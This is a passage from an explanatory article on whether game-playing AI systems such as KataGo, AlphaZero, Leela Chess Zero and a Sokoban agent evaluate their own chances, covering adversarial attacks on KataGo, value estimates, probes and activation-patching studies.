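Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks. It won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network with 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games when KataGo had 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but in a slightly different way. The developers' training had protected KataGo against one version of the attack without teaching it to judge rings correctly in general.

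The defense did make the attack harder. The adversary took about 1,155 GPU-days of extra training, on top of the original 2,223, and won much less often. Wang and colleagues consider it plausible that with far more training on such positions, exploiting KataGo would take a prohibitive amount of compute. KataGo's networks have changed considerably since these tests, so the 2023 win rates may not apply to the current ones.

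#### Why finishing the games didn't help

KataGo never resigns in self-play, so all its training games are in effect continuation games, but they did not correct the mistake. When KataGo plays both sides, each side evaluates the endangered ring as safe, so the capture rarely happens and the confident forecast usually turns out to be right.

The same error can also cause false resignations. If KataGo took over the adversary's side in the middle of a successful attack, it would put that side's chance of winning below 1%, and after three such turns its match settings would make it resign a game that the adversary usually wins. A continuation game would not reveal the mistake, because KataGo would probably miss the capture. KataGo's bias correction can't help until some branch of the search has found the capture.

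### A human opponent with a head start

KataGo rated its chances far too highly against the adversaries. The 1% forecast for KataGo at the start of its 2026 match against Shin Jin-seo was too low. KataGo's own estimate may have been somewhat different, since 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), which cites the South Korean news agency Yonhap, doesn't name the program that produced the figure.

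KataGo nevertheless won the first game decisively. It surprised Shin with an early move (천, 2026, *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*). Shin won the second game, becoming the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*), and went on to win the match 2–1.

Shin's wins don't seem to have relied on a blind spot like the ring. In the second game, according to 羊城晚报, Shin chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo recovered in the middle game, and Shin said afterward that at one point the game had seemed lost. In the third game, the players mostly competed for territory, without fierce fighting. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking.

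KataGo won one of three games, which is consistent with a true winning chance anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The evidence that the 1% estimate was much too low therefore comes mostly from KataGo's earlier victories over professionals with the same handicap.

KataGo's handicap setting corrects for only a small difference in strength. It models the weaker opponent as KataGo with the same network and, at this deficit, a little over half as much search. That opponent would make far fewer mistakes than a human professional.

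A continuation game from this position would not have exposed the error, because KataGo would have played both sides and Black would almost certainly have kept the lead and won. KataGo would have needed results against human players to learn that the position was worth playing against Shin.

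## Does this count as self-evaluation?

Someone watching AlphaGo Zero resign might say that it judged its own chances and gave up. That description combines four claims, and each needs different evidence.

- The estimate predicts the agent's results. Researchers can check this by comparing forecasts with the games the agent goes on to play.
- The estimate affects the agent's choices. They can change the estimate and see whether the moves change.
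- The estimate contains information about this agent, not just about the position. If so, two agents that get different results from the same position should give it different values, and each value should match that agent's own results.
- The ability arose without a training target of its own. Researchers then have to find it inside the network and show that the network uses it.

| Output | Predicts the agent's results? | Affects choices? | Specific to the agent? | Arose without a target? |
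|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value estimate, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | Probably, but few published checks | Yes, in search and resignation | Likely, untested | No |
| Value estimate, MuZero | Probably, but few published checks | Yes, in search | Likely, untested | No |
| Value estimate, KataGo | Mostly, in self-play | Yes, in search and match resignation | Partly, through an extra input | No |
| Error prediction, KataGo | No, it predicts gaps from later search values | Yes, in search | Likely, untested | No |

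The easiest claim to establish is that the value estimates affect the agent's choices, because the search code adds them to the PUCT score. AlphaZero's moves also improved when Boige and colleagues replaced its value estimates. It is harder to establish what the estimates are about.

### The case that it only evaluates the board

The network's input is the position, usually with a few earlier ones. It doesn't include the agent's strength or the length of its searches. If two very different players reach the same position in the same way, the network gives it the same value.

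The training games don't have to be the agent's own. Silver and colleagues trained a comparison network on human games, and it predicted the results of amateurs' games. The Leela Chess Zero network studied in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) learned from games that an earlier model played using search. Its value estimate therefore predicts another agent's results, but a search can use it in the same way.

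On this view, resignation adds nothing to the evaluation. Engineers wrote a rule that compares the value estimate with a threshold, and they could attach the same rule to a program that only counts pieces. MuZero's published pseudocode has a value estimate but no such rule.

Even specialists vary in how they describe KataGo's value output. Wang and colleagues write in one paragraph both that it estimates the win rate from the current state and that it is trained to predict whether the agent wins its self-play game. Wu writes only that it predicts whether the game was won or lost.

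### The reply from the training target

A network can contain information about an agent without receiving that information as input. Self-play results depend on the agent's skill, and training stores their averages in the network's weights. Similarly, a hospital's table of survival rates by diagnosis depends on how good its doctors are, even though a reader looks up only the diagnosis.

A weaker agent should therefore learn different values for some positions than a stronger one. In chess, a king, bishop and knight can force checkmate against a lone king, but the technique is difficult. The correct value is +0.4 for an agent that wins 40% of these endgames and draws the rest, +0.95 for one that wins 95% and draws the rest, and +1 for a perfect player.

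However, a difference between two agents' values would not show that the values are self-evaluations, because the weaker agent's network may simply be worse at evaluating endgames. Its +0.4 counts as information about the agent only if it matches the agent's results.

### A test that would decide

One can compare two checkpoints, A and B, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training. Each plays many games against itself from the same set of positions, with enough randomness for the games to differ. Each position then has two value estimates, v_A and v_B, and two average results, r_A and r_B, all on the scale from −1 to +1.

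If the values are specific to the agents, each should be closer to its own agent's results than to the other's. The total squared error with the correct pairing, minus the total with the results swapped, is

[(v_A − r_A)² + (v_B − r_B)²] − [(v_A − r_B)² + (v_B − r_A)²] = −2(v_A − v_B)(r_A − r_B)

The correct pairing has the lower error when the product on the right is positive on average, meaning that the checkpoint with the higher value tends to get better results. For example, if the two checkpoints' values are 0.5 and 0.9 and their results are 0.4 and 0.95, the total squared error is about 0.01 for the correct pairing and 0.45 for the swapped one.

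A poorly trained network tends to give values near 0, and a weak agent's results also tend to be near 0 because it fails to turn its advantages into wins. The product could therefore be positive even if the network had learned nothing specific about its own play. A fairer comparison would use two agents of similar strength from separate training runs. Such agents can play quite differently. McGrath and colleagues found that, after the opening moves of the Ruy Lopez, two of four AlphaZero training runs gave one standard reply a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8%.

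Varying the search budget would avoid the problem, because the same network can play with 10, 800 or 10,000 visits per move. Its immediate value estimate for a position stays the same, but its results change with the budget. If the estimate matches results at the training budget better than results at much larger budgets, it reflects how the agent plays at the training budget. A better match with results at the larger budgets would support the view that the estimate evaluates only the board. Connect Four would be a good game to start with, because solvers can also compute the result of perfect play.

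A longer search changes the root value by exploring the position further, but the search receives no information about how many visits the agent will have on later moves.

### Studies that come close

No published study seems to have run this test in full. Braun's chess experiment covered half of it by comparing search values at two checkpoints with results from games that were played on. But each checkpoint had a different set of positions, and Braun didn't compare either checkpoint's values with the other's results.

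McGrath and colleagues did evaluate the same positions at many AlphaZero checkpoints. To see what the value estimate depended on, they fitted a simple formula to it:

predicted v = tanh(w · c + b)

Here c is a list of measurements of the board, w gives each one a weight, b is a constant, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. The first version of c contained only the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn.

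They then used six broader measurements from Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess program. Before training, none of the weights was distinguishable from zero. Material and space mattered by 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter only after 8,000 steps, and their weights rose substantially from 32,000 steps onward. The main paper doesn't report how closely the formula reproduced the value estimate, so the weights show which measurements were related to the estimate but not how much of it the six explain.

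The changing weights fit both accounts. Early in training, a network may ignore king safety because it hasn't learned to evaluate it. But if the agent can't yet carry out an attack, an exposed king has little effect on its games, so a correct forecast of those games should also give king safety little weight.

McGrath and colleagues also played checkpoints against each other. The version from 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against the 16,000-step version. Against the 64,000-step version, it won one game of 100 and lost 79. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, thought that the 32,000-step version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. These matches don't test the forecasts directly, because each value is a forecast of how a game would end if the version played against itself.

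Leela's draw estimates provide weaker evidence. The Leela project's guide *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) lists a draw probability at default settings of about 0.43 for one older series of networks and 0.65 for recent networks from another. Stronger chess players tend to draw more often, so the newer networks' higher estimates may reflect their own games. But the guide doesn't give the networks' actual draw rates, and training settings could also explain the difference.

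The developers also let users adjust Leela's win, draw and loss predictions to a chosen Elo rating, as part of an effort to make the predictions more realistic (Lc0, 2023). The network's own estimate is therefore tied to a particular level of play, and a person has to supply any other level.

KataGo's handicap setting gives the network information about the players. In *KataGo new run*, posted in January 2020 under the name lightvector, Wu explained that the side with fewer visits in training still tries to play its best moves. During handicap play, an input marks White as stronger and Black as weaker, although neither side's search changes. The value then depends on this input as well as the board. The network can't check the input, so the forecast changes even if a user enters an advantage that doesn't exist.

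### Predicting its own mistakes

In one respect, KataGo's error prediction comes closer to self-evaluation, because it is a judgment about another of the network's own outputs.

The deflationary objection applies here too, because KataGo's developers chose the training target, added the output and wrote the code that uses it. The output may also describe the board more than the network. Fights are hard for every Go program, and a network could predict most of its errors by recognizing fights.

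Researchers could also swap error predictions between two networks that make different mistakes, and check whether each network's predictions fit its own errors better than the other network's errors. If they fit both equally well, the predictions measure how difficult a position is in general. If they fit its own errors better, the network has learned something about its particular weaknesses, even though engineers designed it to make these predictions.

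A positive result would still not cover errors that the search also makes, such as KataGo's misjudgment of the ring of stones in the adversarial games.

### What probes find in AlphaZero

All the outputs discussed so far have training targets. Researchers look for abilities that have no training target by studying the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They often use a probe, a small model trained to predict something of interest from the activations.

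McGrath and colleagues trained probes on AlphaZero's 20 layers, each with 16,384 activations, at many points during AlphaZero's training. They used 100,000 positions from human games to train the probes and 30,000 others to test them. The concepts came from Stockfish 8's evaluation function and from 116 definitions of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops or can capture the enemy queen. Each probe was linear, so it only added up weighted activations, and a penalty made it use few activations. These restrictions made the probes less able to work out a concept by themselves.

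For comparison, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw board, on an untrained network and on random labels. Many concepts were much easier to predict from the trained network. From 64,000 training steps onward, a probe after ten layers could explain more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and their accuracy increased through the layers. The researchers take this as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead.

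Stockfish's measure of threats was easiest to predict from the network's earlier layers and harder to predict from later ones. The network may have used this information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

These concepts all describe the board, so the study doesn't show whether AlphaZero represents anything about its own ability. A follow-up, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searches for concepts that people don't already have, so it isn't limited to a list written in advance.

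McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that even a successful probe may have detected something that only correlates with the concept, and that the network may not use the information at all. Interventions test this by changing the activations and observing what the network does.

### Changing the activations in Leela

Jenner and colleagues looked for evidence of look-ahead in Leela's policy network when it runs without search. They chose about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. They number the moves so that the network's side makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

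Researchers ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for example with one piece removed. Then they copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original run. If the network uses the information stored for that square, its answer should get worse.

The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the squares not expected to matter, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

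One connection in the network carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a larger effect than removing the other 4,095 connections in the same part of the network. A probe predicted the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when applied to a network with random weights.

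This is good evidence that the network uses future moves, although training never gave it a separate target for them. It doesn't show how often the network does so, because the puzzles were selected to make look-ahead likely. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same policy network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines, but that this depends heavily on the position.

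Look-ahead also does not always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that each layer of this network would choose. They collected 8,648 puzzles that a middle layer solved but the final output got wrong. Jenner and colleagues' tests still detected working look-ahead in these puzzles. Later layers shifted toward safer moves, and 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

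In 97.0% of these positions, the value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the one after the policy's preferred move. The network still preferred the wrong move because its policy doesn't use the value output. When Sandmann and colleagues added the search used in training, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average. This can't all be attributed to the value estimates, since 45.6% of the puzzles end in checkmate and a search may reach the actual result. Still, the value estimate affects Leela's moves mainly because engineers built a search that uses it.

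### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The clearest evidence that an agent represents its own future internally comes from DRC, an agent trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. DRC has no search and no separate model of the rules. Its network repeats its computation three times before each move.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three requirements for saying that an agent plans. Probes must find representations of future actions, the plans must develop and improve as the agent computes, and changing the plans must change what the agent does.

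For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter and the direction in which it would next push a box off. Their predictions were much more accurate when they used the network's activations instead of the visible board. The plans they decoded also became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation.

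For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added activations that marked the short route as unused and others that pointed toward the long route, then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates for changes to each of the network's three layers, with random changes of similar size for comparison.

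| Route changed | Layer | Changes based on probes | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes worked surprisingly often, and their success rate varied widely, so a high success rate would be weak evidence without this comparison. The long route was worse than the one the agent normally takes. The representations therefore describe what this agent will do, not just the best solution to the level.

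Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found much of the mechanism in another copy of DRC. Certain groups of activations, called channels, store the planned path for each direction. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. When two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other.

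Removing the stored memory from 59 of these channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Removing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the larger number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare these activations to a value function because they help the network choose between paths. But they don't match the value defined by the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 points for each step, because they don't encode a path's length. The agent tends to choose short paths because they connect to the target sooner. The activations rate possible routes, but neither study shows that they predict whether this agent will succeed.

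### Why an untrained ability needs stronger evidence

Sokoban also shows why an accurate probe isn't enough. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the agent's next action, they succeeded 53.2% of the time using the channels for the agent's movement, but only 20.7% of the time using a probe for the same movement. They conclude that the probe had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

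Interventions can also mislead, because a large change may disrupt the network in ways unrelated to the concept. In the best ones, researchers predict a specific new behavior, such as taking the long route, and compare the result with the effects of random changes.

Researchers know where to find a trained output like the value estimate, what it represents and which results to compare it with. If it is accurate on new games, the agent has learned to forecast their results. To test for an untrained ability, researchers choose the concept, the layer, the probe and often the positions, so they have many chances to find an accidental match. The agent may also behave as if it had the ability while relying on simpler patterns.

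To show that a game agent had developed its own assessment of its ability, researchers would have to find activations that predict its successes better than the position and the trained value estimate do. They would then have to change those activations and see the agent act differently, for example by choosing a simpler line when the change lowered its predicted chance of handling a complicated one. Researchers have not done this in any of the studies of AlphaZero, Leela or DRC.
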